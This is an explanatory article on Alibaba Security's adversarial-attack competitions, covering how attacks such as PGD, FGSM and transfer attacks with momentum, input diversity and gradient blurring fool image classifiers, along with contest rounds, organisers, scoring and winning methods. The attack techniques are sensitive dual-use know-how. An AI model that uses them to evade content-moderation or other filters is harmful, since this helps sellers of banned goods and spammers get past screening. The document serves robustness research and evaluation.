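# Alibaba Security's adversarial-attack competitions on the Tianchi platform

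## Adversarial examples and how an attack is measured

From 2019, Alibaba's security department ran the Security AI Challenger series, a numbered set of public competitions on Tianchi, Alibaba Cloud's platform for data-science contests. Teams mostly tried to make machine-learning models fail, though in some rounds they built defences. Tsinghua University in Beijing was the main academic partner. The targets included image classifiers, object detectors, face recognition and filters for abusive text. The contests drew on research into adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong while a person still reads them correctly.

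Adversarial examples matter to a marketplace because it relies on software to screen listings and messages that are too numerous for people to check. A seller of banned goods profits if a retouched photograph gets past the image check, and a spammer profits if an odd spelling gets past the text filter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, name pornography detectors and spam classifiers among the likely targets. They are less persuaded by researchers' favourite example of a self-driving car misreading a road sign, because few people stand to make money from it.

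### Why a small change can flip a decision

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y. It is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

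The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss changes when one variable increases slightly. A developer training a model computes the slopes for the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the pixels to change the image in a way that raises the loss.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score changes by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of the weights. The change in score grows with the number of values, even though no value moves by more than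 ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.1 and every shift is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score changes by about 9.2. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically change it by less than 0.2.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel's brightness could change by 0.25, a quarter of the full range. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

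The argument from linearity is at best a rough guide for deep networks, which stack many layers and are not linear overall. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually fall in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's output bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021) reviewed the rival explanations, from limited training data to badly chosen loss functions, in the Chinese survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning Models* and found no settled theory. Attackers can still follow the gradient without one.

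### The attacker's problem and a step of PGD

Write δ for the attacker's change to the image, with one entry δᵢ for each pixel value. The attacker's problem is

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every i.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any one pixel value may change. Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers often write the budget as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Every value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 255.

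*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example in the same terms. Given an image that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of it that the model puts in another class. The definition assumes that so small a change cannot alter what the image shows, so no person has to check. The attacker optimizes a loss instead of the predicted class itself, because the predicted class stays the same over wide ranges of images and then changes abruptly, which leaves no gradient to follow.

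Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only each slope's direction, and α is the step size. The projection Π takes any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the edge of the budget. (The name has "descent" in it because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

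A three-pixel classifier is small enough to attack by hand. This one computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when s is negative. The image (0.50, 0.40, 0.50) shows a cat, and the classifier labels it correctly because its score is 1.00 − 1.20 + 0.50 = 0.30. When the true answer is cat, the usual loss for a two-class model of this kind is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.55 here. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (−0.85, 1.28, −0.43), so the attacker darkens the outer pixels and brightens the middle one to increase the loss. The attack has a budget of ε = 0.10 and a step of α = 0.04.

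| Step | Pixels | Score | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.40, 0.50) | 0.30 | 0.55 | cat |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44, 0.46) | 0.06 | 0.66 | cat |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.48, 0.42) | −0.18 | 0.79 | dog |
| 3, before projection | (0.38, 0.52, 0.38) | −0.42 | 0.93 | dog |
| 3, after projection | (0.40, 0.50, 0.40) | −0.30 | 0.85 | dog |

The answer changes at step 2. Step 3 would leave each pixel 0.12 from its starting value, so the projection reduces that distance to 0.10, and further steps change nothing. A single step of size ε would have produced the same image, because the slopes of a linear score never change sign. That one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image changes, so an attacker who recomputes them after each small step finds examples that one large step misses.

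We can also prove when attacks on the toy classifier must fail. The absolute values of its weights add up to 6, so a budget of ε can lower the score by at most 6ε. If ε is below 0.05, no attack can make the classifier label this cat a dog. The same calculation is usually infeasible for a deep network, which makes robustness hard to measure.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. The budget ε defines part of what the attacker may change. The attacker is also assumed to alter only the input, and only when the model is in use. Li and colleagues distinguish such attacks from poisoning and backdoors, which corrupt a model during training, and from attempts to steal the model.

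An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so the attacker raises the loss on the correct answer y, L(f(x + δ), y). A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer t, so the attacker lowers L(f(x + δ), t). For example, someone trying to pass as a named colleague at a face-recognition gate needs a targeted attack.

A white-box attacker can use the target model's outputs and gradients, while a black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradients by sending the target many slightly different inputs and comparing its outputs, but a stream of queries is easy to notice. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on their own surrogate model and then tries them on the target. This often works, even between models with different designs and different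 training data.

Transfer attacks needed larger perturbations than white-box attacks in a test by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), described in *A Brief Introduction to Visual Adversarial Samples*. Using two face photographs, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a recognition model mistake the first person for the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, gradient attacks on the model ArcFace needed 0.022 to 0.024, about 6 levels out of 255. Query attacks needed 0.020 to 0.031. Images prepared on ArcFace and tried on another model, CosFace, needed 0.16 to 0.35, with the lower figures coming from methods that use momentum or other aids to transfer. FGSM failed altogether. At 0.16 a pixel can change by 41 levels, which is hard to hide. The test used only one pair of faces, and the transfer attacks targeted a different model from the rest, so the exact ratio means little. Carlini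 and colleagues would expect transfer attacks to be harder than white-box attacks, and they tell researchers to check for this difference and to suspect a faulty test if they don't find it.

A dishonest seller fits this scheme only loosely. The seller has no access to the marketplace's model, but can change a photograph by far more than 8/255 as long as buyers still recognise the goods. Text has no pixels, so a spammer has to swap whole characters or words. Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A good score at 8/255 is still weak evidence that a marketplace filter would hold, because real attackers can make larger changes.

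### Adversarial training, and why a failed attack proves little

Adversarial training uses the attack as a defence. Mądry and colleagues describe it as one optimisation inside another. The inner one alters each image to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, and the outer one finds the weights that minimise the average of that loss. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current model on each batch of training images, updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats.

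They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. A network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%, but the network still classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20.

Those last three percentages are robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the remainder, which is 54.2% for 20-step PGD. That figure includes the 12.7% of images that the network got wrong before they were altered. Papers differ on whether to count such images, and leaving them out here gives a success rate of about 48%. The 2021 round of the Alibaba series counted them, scoring each entry by the share of all test images that the defended models misclassified,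 averaged over the models (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*). The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

The fall from 56.1% to 45.8% came from a better attack on the same network. An adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image, but if an attack finds none, a better attack still might. Accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

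Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, and ran it on 49 models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and in 13 cases the drop was more than 10 percentage points. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but another defence dropped from 31.4% to zero. One version of PGD had left 89.48% of images correctly classified on that defence, while another version, which used a different loss and targeted a chosen wrong class, left none.

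A common cause of such failures is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that slowing an attack down, say from one second to ten, doesn't make a model more robust either. This matters for any contest that caps computing time, as the 2021 round did.

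Only a proof gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. Such proofs usually need a network designed for them, and Carlini and colleagues note that the proofs often certify far less robustness than the best unproven defences appear to have when attacked.

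Most published figures are therefore open to revision. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) used a program to choose a set of attacks and tested them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The attacks beat the strongest evaluation then known for 29 of those defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, and its best ImageNet model 62.12% at 4/255. On unaltered images, these models score 93.6% and 78.80%, which is 5.9 and 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifiers.

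## Who ran the series and what each round asked for

### The IJCAI-19 forerunner

Before the numbered rounds, Alibaba ran the IJCAI-19 Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge, named after the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. According to the proposal that IJCAI (2019) published, all three organisers worked for Alibaba. Yuan He, a staff engineer in the security department, worked on an AI system for content moderation, the screening of what users post. Hui Xue led a team of more than 50 engineers and scientists who built AI for the same department. Yiting Wang ran Tianchi.

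The organisers described AI systems in social networks and online commerce as a "vulnerable and lucrative target", and said they wanted to give practitioners a place to explore model security. They set three tasks: an untargeted attack, a targeted attack and a defence. Entrants would work with 110,000 product photographs in 110 categories. The organisers believed no earlier contest of this kind had used pictures from an online marketplace.

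The proposal's tentative schedule runs from 15 February to 31 May 2018. The year is almost certainly a mistake for 2019, since the contest has 2019 in its name and the proposal lists the 2018 IJCAI contest on Tianchi as already launched.

Tianchi gave the security department a large pool of potential entrants. By the organisers' count, the platform had hosted more than 100 competitions since 2014 and drawn 250,000 players from 93 countries and regions. More than 1,000 teams registered for the IJCAI-19 contest, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI*, and the winners were to present their work at a workshop on business security in Macau. The same article describes how Alibaba Security's Turing Lab also used adversarial examples in captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The lab added small perturbations to the puzzles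 so that people could still solve them but software mostly could not.

The format was not new. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, with more than 100 teams in its final round. A group including Wieland Brendel of the University of Tübingen then proposed a contest, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), that would test entries on tens of cloud machines at once.

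### Tsinghua and the other partners

Alibaba's partner at Tsinghua was the TSAIL machine-learning group, which had competed in such contests itself. TSAIL won all three tracks in 2017 and an invitational contest at the DEF CON security conference in 2018 (Alibaba Cloud, 2018). Two of its members, Yinpeng Dong and Tianyu Pang, later helped organise Alibaba's 2021 contests.

Alibaba and Tsinghua ran two contests that year with a workshop at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Entrants wrote white-box attacks on defended classifiers in one, and in the other attacked ImageNet classifiers with no limit on how far a pixel could change. Tianchi hosted the white-box contest, and entrants wrote their attacks for ARES, Tsinghua's software for measuring robustness. Dong and colleagues then put the five best attacks into a public benchmark on a Tsinghua website, where other researchers could upload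 their own attacks and defences.

The two partners each seem to have led one contest. Tsinghua researchers are listed first on the report on defended classifiers, and Alibaba staff are listed first on Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. Xue and He, the IJCAI-19 organisers, co-wrote both.

RealAI, a company linked to Tsinghua, also helped organise the contests. Dong and the Tsinghua professor Jun Zhu listed RealAI as a second affiliation in both reports, and Jiayu Tang, a third organiser of the contest on defended classifiers, listed only RealAI.

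American universities were also involved, though probably less so. Hang Su of Tsinghua announced the contests to vision researchers in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021), which names the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign as a third organiser. CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021) lists Dawn Song of Berkeley and Bo Li of Illinois among the faculty organisers, along with Zhu, Su, Xue and He. Neither Song nor Li co-wrote either contest report, so they may have worked more on the workshop than on the contests.

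### The rounds in order

In the table, a question mark after an entry marks an inference, and a question mark alone marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Round | Date | Task | Partner | Linked conference | Prizes | Teams reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forerunner | Feb–May 2019 (planned) | Attack or defend classifiers of product photographs | ? | IJCAI-19 | ? | over 1,000 |
| 1? | 2019? | Attack face recognition | ? | ? | ? | ? |
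| 2? | after mid-2019? | Attack ImageNet classifiers | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | 2020? | Attack text classifiers | ? | ? | included a "fancy idea" award | 1,175 |
| 4 | 2020 | Hide objects from detectors with adversarial patches | ? | CIKM 2020 | ? | 1,701 |
| 5? | ? | Forged images | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 6? | early 2021 | White-box attacks on defended classifiers | Tsinghua, Illinois | CVPR 2021 workshop | share of $100,000 | over 1,600 |
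| 6? | early 2021 | Attack ImageNet classifiers without a pixel budget | Tsinghua, Illinois | CVPR 2021 workshop | share of $100,000 | 1,559 |
| 7? | 2021 | Detect logos in product photographs despite noise | ? | ACM Multimedia 2021 | ? | 36,489 |
| 8 | by Feb 2022 | Build training data that makes classifiers robust | Tsinghua | AAAI 2022 workshop | ? | 3,691 |

The three firm contest numbers come from entrants. The Kandi software catalogue's entry for one competitor's code, *TextualAdversarialAttack-Tianchi*, lists the text contest as the third in the series. *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020) lists the detection contest as the fourth and links it to CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. *Data-Centric Robust Learning on ML Models*, by Wang and Fang, who won the training-data contest, lists that contest as number VIII.

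That leaves five numbers (1, 2, 5, 6 and 7) for six contests. The two CVPR contests may have shared a number, since they shared an announcement and a prize pool. Alternatively, the logo contest may have been outside the series. Alibaba ran it on Tianchi, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Logo Detection in E-Commerce Images by Data Augmentation*, call it a "Grand Challenge" of the ACM Multimedia conference and do not mention the series. The table assumes that the CVPR contests shared a number. Either way, the face-recognition and ImageNet contests probably came first and second, because the forged-image contest is believed to have been later.

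The ImageNet contest can be dated only roughly, from the code its third-place team published as *Attack-ImageNet* (Equationliu), which requires a version of the pandas data library released in July 2019. The workshop for round 8 met on 28 February 2022, and whether Alibaba held a ninth round is unconfirmed. AAP's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024) describes a later contest on defending large models, which took registrations on Tianchi but was not a round of the series.

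The organisers of round 4 wanted to expose weaknesses in object detectors and warn people working in the field, according to the description that FenHua reproduces. They chose four detectors, let entrants inspect two and kept the other two hidden. The logo contest and round 8 instead asked entrants to make models more reliable. In round 8, entrants submitted a training set of at most 50,000 images, and the organisers trained the models on it. AAAI (2022), whose workshop accompanied the round, described this as the reverse of the usual contest, in which the data are fixed and entrants improve the model.

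The images also changed after the forerunner. The IJCAI-19 contest used product photographs, the kind of data Alibaba handles, but the detection contest used COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The CVPR contests and round 8 used ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Only the logo contest, which had 515 classes of logo, is known to have returned to shopping pictures. Results on public data are easy to compare with published research, but they show less about how well a marketplace's own filters would withstand attacks.

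### What the team counts mean

Most of the teams counted in these contests probably registered but never submitted anything. The clearest evidence comes from the unrestricted ImageNet contest. The winners, Liu, Zhang and Zhang, say in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) that they finished first of 1,559 teams. The organizers, Chen, Mao and colleagues, describe 3,007 submissions from "around one hundred teams". Both can be right if 1,559 teams signed up and about one in fifteen submitted anything. The active teams would then have averaged about 30 submissions each, which is reasonable when entrants can see their score and try again.

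The contest on defended classifiers shows a similar gap. Dong and colleagues report more than 1,600 teams but just over 2,500 submissions, fewer than two per team, and about 100 attacks they considered high-quality. If its active teams submitted as often as those in the ImageNet contest, fewer than 100 teams were active.

Sources don't distinguish consistently between teams and participants. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets*, say they competed against 3,691 "participants" in round 8, while Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, give the same figure as a number of teams. Only the top 50 could advance to the second stage.

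This affects how to read an entrant's rank. FenHua's seventh place out of 1,701 in the detection contest looks like the top 0.4% of the field. If only about a hundred teams were active, as in the ImageNet contest, it was the top 7%, which is still good but weaker evidence of a strong method. Counting only active teams, the unrestricted contest was about the same size as the 2017 final at NIPS, not fifteen times larger.

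The logo contest's figure of 36,489 is ten times the count for round 8 and more than twenty times that of any attack contest. More people know how to train a detector than how to attack one, so the task probably had wider appeal, but that seems too small a difference to explain the whole gap. It is safest to treat the figure as a count of registrations, which is a poor measure of how many people worked on robustness.

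### Who placed

Universities and research institutes took all the leading places in the two CVPR contests. The affiliations below come from the organisers' reports. Those for fifth and sixth place in the contest on defended classifiers, and for third and fourth in the unrestricted contest, are inferred from author order.

| Place | Defended classifiers | Unrestricted attacks on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
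| 1 | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | Peking University; University of Waterloo |
| 2 | University of Macau; Chinese Academy of Sciences | Tsinghua University |
| 3 | ShanghaiTech University | Beijing Institute of Technology; Guangzhou University |
| 4 | Huazhong University of Science and Technology | Beihang University; KAIST (South Korea) |
| 5 | Indiana University Bloomington; University of Wisconsin–Madison | Army Engineering University of the PLA |
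| 6 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | not listed |

Two of the five members of the second-placed team in the unrestricted contest, Xiao Yang and Wenzhao Xiang, also appear among the organising group's authors. This overlap is a weakness in a contest with cash prizes, because an organiser might know which models were kept hidden, which would be a serious advantage in a transfer attack. The scores don't suggest that the team had such help. Its attack success rate in the first stage was 46%, compared with 78% to 95% for the other four teams in the top five, and it finished second because of the scores from human judges, who rated how natural the altered images looked.

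The fifth-placed team, with seven authors listed in the report, came from a university of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Their result shows that researchers at a military university were working on adversarial attacks and were willing to compete under their institution's name. It does not show that Alibaba gave the army anything special, since the images were public and the organisers published the leading methods.

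Several people entered more than one contest. The account that published the third-placed ImageNet entry also hosts the code of Liu, Zhang and Zhang, the 2021 winners. The team Kanra came fifth against the defended classifiers and won round 8, and Zihao Wang was the one member in both line-ups. Huanqian Yan of Beihang University co-wrote the paper behind the seventh-placed detection entry and was apparently in the team that came fourth in the unrestricted contest. Returning entrants would be expected if the active field was small. They also suggest that the series helped a few researchers build experience with different kinds of target.

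In round 8, a team from the Harbin Institute of Technology came third in the first stage and fourth in the second, according to Zhong and colleagues. Liu, Wang and colleagues, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, came eighth.

### What entrants gained

The advertised prize pool for the CVPR contests was $100,000. Su announced prizes of $20,000 for first place, $10,000 for second, $5,000 for third, $3,000 each for fourth to sixth, and $2,000 each for seventh to tenth. Those prizes add up to $52,000. The list probably applied to each contest separately, because two sets come to $104,000, close to the advertised total. Creative teams could also win a "fancy idea" award, a boxed medal from Alibaba's twentieth anniversary. The team that finished twelfth in the text contest had received a similar award.

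Publication may have mattered more to students than a medal. The organisers made members of the leading teams co-authors of both 2021 reports, and winners had time to present their results at the CVPR workshop on 19 June. Some entrants also turned their methods into papers. Liu, Zhang and Zhang developed their winning entry into a more general method for choosing the smallest change that will transfer to a hidden model. The fifth-placed logo team, Chen, Li and colleagues, published its solution in the proceedings of ACM Multimedia in October 2021. The Harbin and Huazhong teams also wrote up their round 8 entries.

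Alibaba also used the contests to recruit. Su's announcement promised the top 20 teams a "green channel", or fast track, into Alibaba Security's campus hiring. It is unknown how many people used it. Chuanbiao Song, who came fourth against the defended classifiers in 2021 with a team from Huazhong University, may have later joined Ant Group, the financial-technology company affiliated with Alibaba. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) lists someone of that name at Ant Group, but this may be a different person, and even if it is the same one, the contest may not have led to the job.

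## Attacking image classifiers without seeing inside them

Entrants in Alibaba's 2021 ImageNet contest could not see inside the classifiers they had to fool. They used surrogate models to alter photographs on their own machines, then uploaded the results. In a strict transfer attack, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines it, the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the images. The contest was less strict, because teams saw a score for their uploads and could adjust. Even a little feedback can help a great deal. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that used 20 surrogates, changed how heavily each was weighted after every response from the target, and needed only three queries on average to produce a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

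### Why an attack carries over

Classifiers that learn the same classes from similar photographs rely on many of the same features, such as the texture of fur or the outline of a wheel. A change that keeps the surrogate from detecting those features will often do the same to the target. But each model also has its own quirks, and PGD exploits the surrogate's because it makes whatever changes raise the surrogate's loss. Liu and colleagues, who won the 2021 contest, compare this to overfitting, with the surrogates as the training data and the perturbation as what the attacker fits to them. A perturbation that fits one surrogate too closely will fail on other models.

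Averaging helps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, split the gradient from one crop of an image into a part that all crops share and a remainder peculiar to that crop. Suppose the remainder has variance σ², and the remainders of different crops have an average correlation of ρ. Averaging K gradients keeps the shared part intact and leaves a remainder whose variance is at most

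σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

Averaging nine uncorrelated gradients reduces the variance to 11% of its original size. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls only to 29%, and adding more gradients cannot bring the bound below 20%. The same reasoning applies to gradients from different surrogates, so attackers want surrogates that differ from one another.

Liu and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well when the surrogate and target have similar designs. They also transfer much more easily from vision transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compare the patches with each other, while convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. In a test in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a momentum attack built on four surrogates fooled two convolutional networks on about 78% of images, but two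 transformers on only 30% and 34%. Against four defended models, it succeeded on 28% to 42%.

### Four additions to PGD

Four of the top five teams in 2021 built on the same family of improvements to PGD. The winners' version, as Chen and colleagues give it, is

gₜ = W ∗ ∇ₓL(f(T(xₜ, p)), y)

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁) ).

The last line is the PGD step from the first section, with m in place of the raw gradient. The running total m starts at zero, and ‖gₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in gₜ.

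The second line is **momentum (MI)**. The attacker keeps a fraction μ of the previous total and adds the new gradient, scaled so that each step counts equally. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Plain PGD moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 0.8, the totals are 0.3, 0.14 and 0.31, so the pixel moves up each time. A direction that persists across steps is more likely to reflect something the target shares.

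**Diverse inputs (DI)** is the function T. With probability p, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work at many scales and positions. Liu and colleagues resized the image to between 90% and 110% of its original side length, padded it to 110%, and then shrank it to the model's input size.

**Translation invariance (TI)** blurs the gradient with the kernel W, typically a 5 × 5 grid of weights, to make the perturbation robust to small shifts of the image. The blur approximates shifting the image in every direction, computing a gradient each time and averaging the results. A network that responds almost identically to a shifted image has almost the same gradient, only shifted, so the attacker can compute one gradient and average shifted copies of it, which is the same as blurring it.

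**The ensemble** is inside f. The attacker averages the scores of several surrogates and attacks the average.

Organisers Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang, Hang Su and Jun Zhu of Tsinghua, the contest's academic partner, had helped to introduce momentum attacks in 2018 and the kernel method in 2019. Much of the contest therefore consisted of outsiders refining Tsinghua's techniques.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding TI and momentum to DI mainly let the attacker succeed about as often with a much smaller change to the image. They attacked a hidden Inception-ResNet-v2 with three surrogates on 1,000 images and looked for the budget that gave the most success per level of pixel change. DI alone fooled the target on 61.1% of images with a budget of about 13 levels out of 255. Adding TI lowered success to 57.3%, but at about 9 levels. With momentum as well, success was 63.9% at slightly under 9 levels.

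### The rounds of 2019

Entrants in the IJCAI-19 contest could use its product photographs to improve both attacks and defences, according to the proposal IJCAI published. A team could therefore train surrogate models on the same sort of pictures as the targets, which should make transfer easier. A real attacker could do something similar by collecting photographs from a marketplace. The proposal sets no scoring rule, so we can't tell from it how much a successful team had to alter the photographs.

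In the early ImageNet round, Equationliu's third-place entry ran PGD with a shrinking step size on several adversarially trained models, averaging their scores. It also combined the losses from several sizes of the image and from its mirror image, which serves much the same purpose as DI. The loss balanced pushing the image away from the right class against pulling it towards a particular wrong one. Adversarially trained surrogates suited an attack on defended models, since models with similar training tend to share weaknesses.

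### The 2021 contest and its machine score

The Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet contest was the sixth round of the Security AI Challenger series, according to the fourth-placed team's code repository, *Attack classification models with transferability*. Alibaba picked 15 validation images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using only images the target models classified correctly. Unlike in the contest on defended classifiers, any mistake on an altered image was therefore caused by the attack.

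The organisers split the 15,000 images into three sets of 5,000, one for each stage. The stage I targets were EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v4, three networks of different designs. All three padded and blurred each input image as a mild defence. Stage II lasted seven days and used new images and models. The targets were now EfficientNet-L2, ResNeSt-269 and ViT-Large, a vision transformer. These changes would put a team at a disadvantage if it had only tuned its attack to the stage I scores.

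The ten teams with the best stage II scores reached the final, along with ten lower-ranked teams that the organisers' experts chose. Finalists submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on the last 5,000 images, which no entrant had seen.

In the first two stages a program scored each entry:

score = 100 × attack success rate × S_FID × S_LPIPS.

The last two factors measure damage to the images. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares two whole collections. A neural network turns every image into a list of features, and FID measures how far the average and spread of those features differ between the originals and the altered images. The contest converted it to a factor between 0 and 1:

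S_FID = √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200).

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares each altered image with its own original. It feeds both to a network called VGG and measures the distance between their features at several layers. The contest treated any value below 0.2 as 0.2 and any value above 0.7 as 0.7, then computed

S_LPIPS = √(1 − 2(LPIPS − 0.2)).

An entry that fools the models on 80% of images, with an FID of 40 and an LPIPS of 0.3, scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.894 × 0.894, or 64. An LPIPS under 0.2 does not lower the score. Chen and colleagues included LPIPS mainly to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures from public collections that already fool classifiers.

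The table gives the results for the five leading teams. The image factor is the stage II score divided by the success rate, so it combines S_FID and S_LPIPS.

| Team | Stage I success | Stage I score | Stage II success | Stage II score | Stage II image factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 86.96% | 81.98 | 82.76% | 74.93 | 0.91 | 2210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08% | 42.40 | 76.04% | 57.32 | 0.75 | 2114 |
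| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 84.69 | 76.6% | 63.31 | 0.83 | 1861 |
| Advers | 95.14% | 87.80 | 80.0% | 66.27 | 0.83 | 1816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 71.17 | 80.0% | 56.37 | 0.70 | 1805 |

Stage II success rates were within seven percentage points of each other, so the ranking depended heavily on how well each team preserved the images.

### How the five leading teams attacked

AdvRandom, the team of Liu and colleagues, observed that some photographs need a much larger change than others to fool a classifier. A fixed budget distorts the easy images more than necessary and fails on the hard ones. The team therefore tried budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 levels in turn. After each attack on one ensemble of eight models, it checked the result on a second ensemble of eight not used to make the perturbation. If the second ensemble gave the correct class a probability below 1%, the team stopped.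 For example, if the correct class still got 30% at a budget of 6 but only 0.5% at 8, the team would submit the image made with a budget of 8.

Like a validation set in machine learning, the second ensemble tests whether the perturbation works on models it wasn't fitted to. If the two ensembles are too alike, the image passes this test too early and then fails on the real target. Liu and colleagues chose how to divide the available models using only the transfer rates between them. They favoured splits in which attacks transfer poorly between models, both within each group and across the two. They built a measure from these rates, with lower values indicating a better split, and its correlation with the attack's total score averaged about −0.82.

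In their later test on Inception-ResNet-v2, the adaptive budget raised success from 63.9% to 69.4% and cut the typical budget from about 8.7 levels to 7.4. The 7.4 is a harmonic mean, since budgets varied. They chose the stopping threshold by checking results on the target model, so a fully blind attacker should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

GoodAdv altered an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail, to which the eye is less sensitive. The team multiplied the strength of each pattern by an adjustable weight, then converted the result back to an image. They used the surrogate's gradient to choose the weights. High-frequency weights changed faster than low-frequency ones, so most of the disturbance fell in fine detail. All three colour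 channels shared the same weights, which limited odd tints. Because the method multiplies, it can strengthen or weaken patterns already in the photograph but cannot add new ones.

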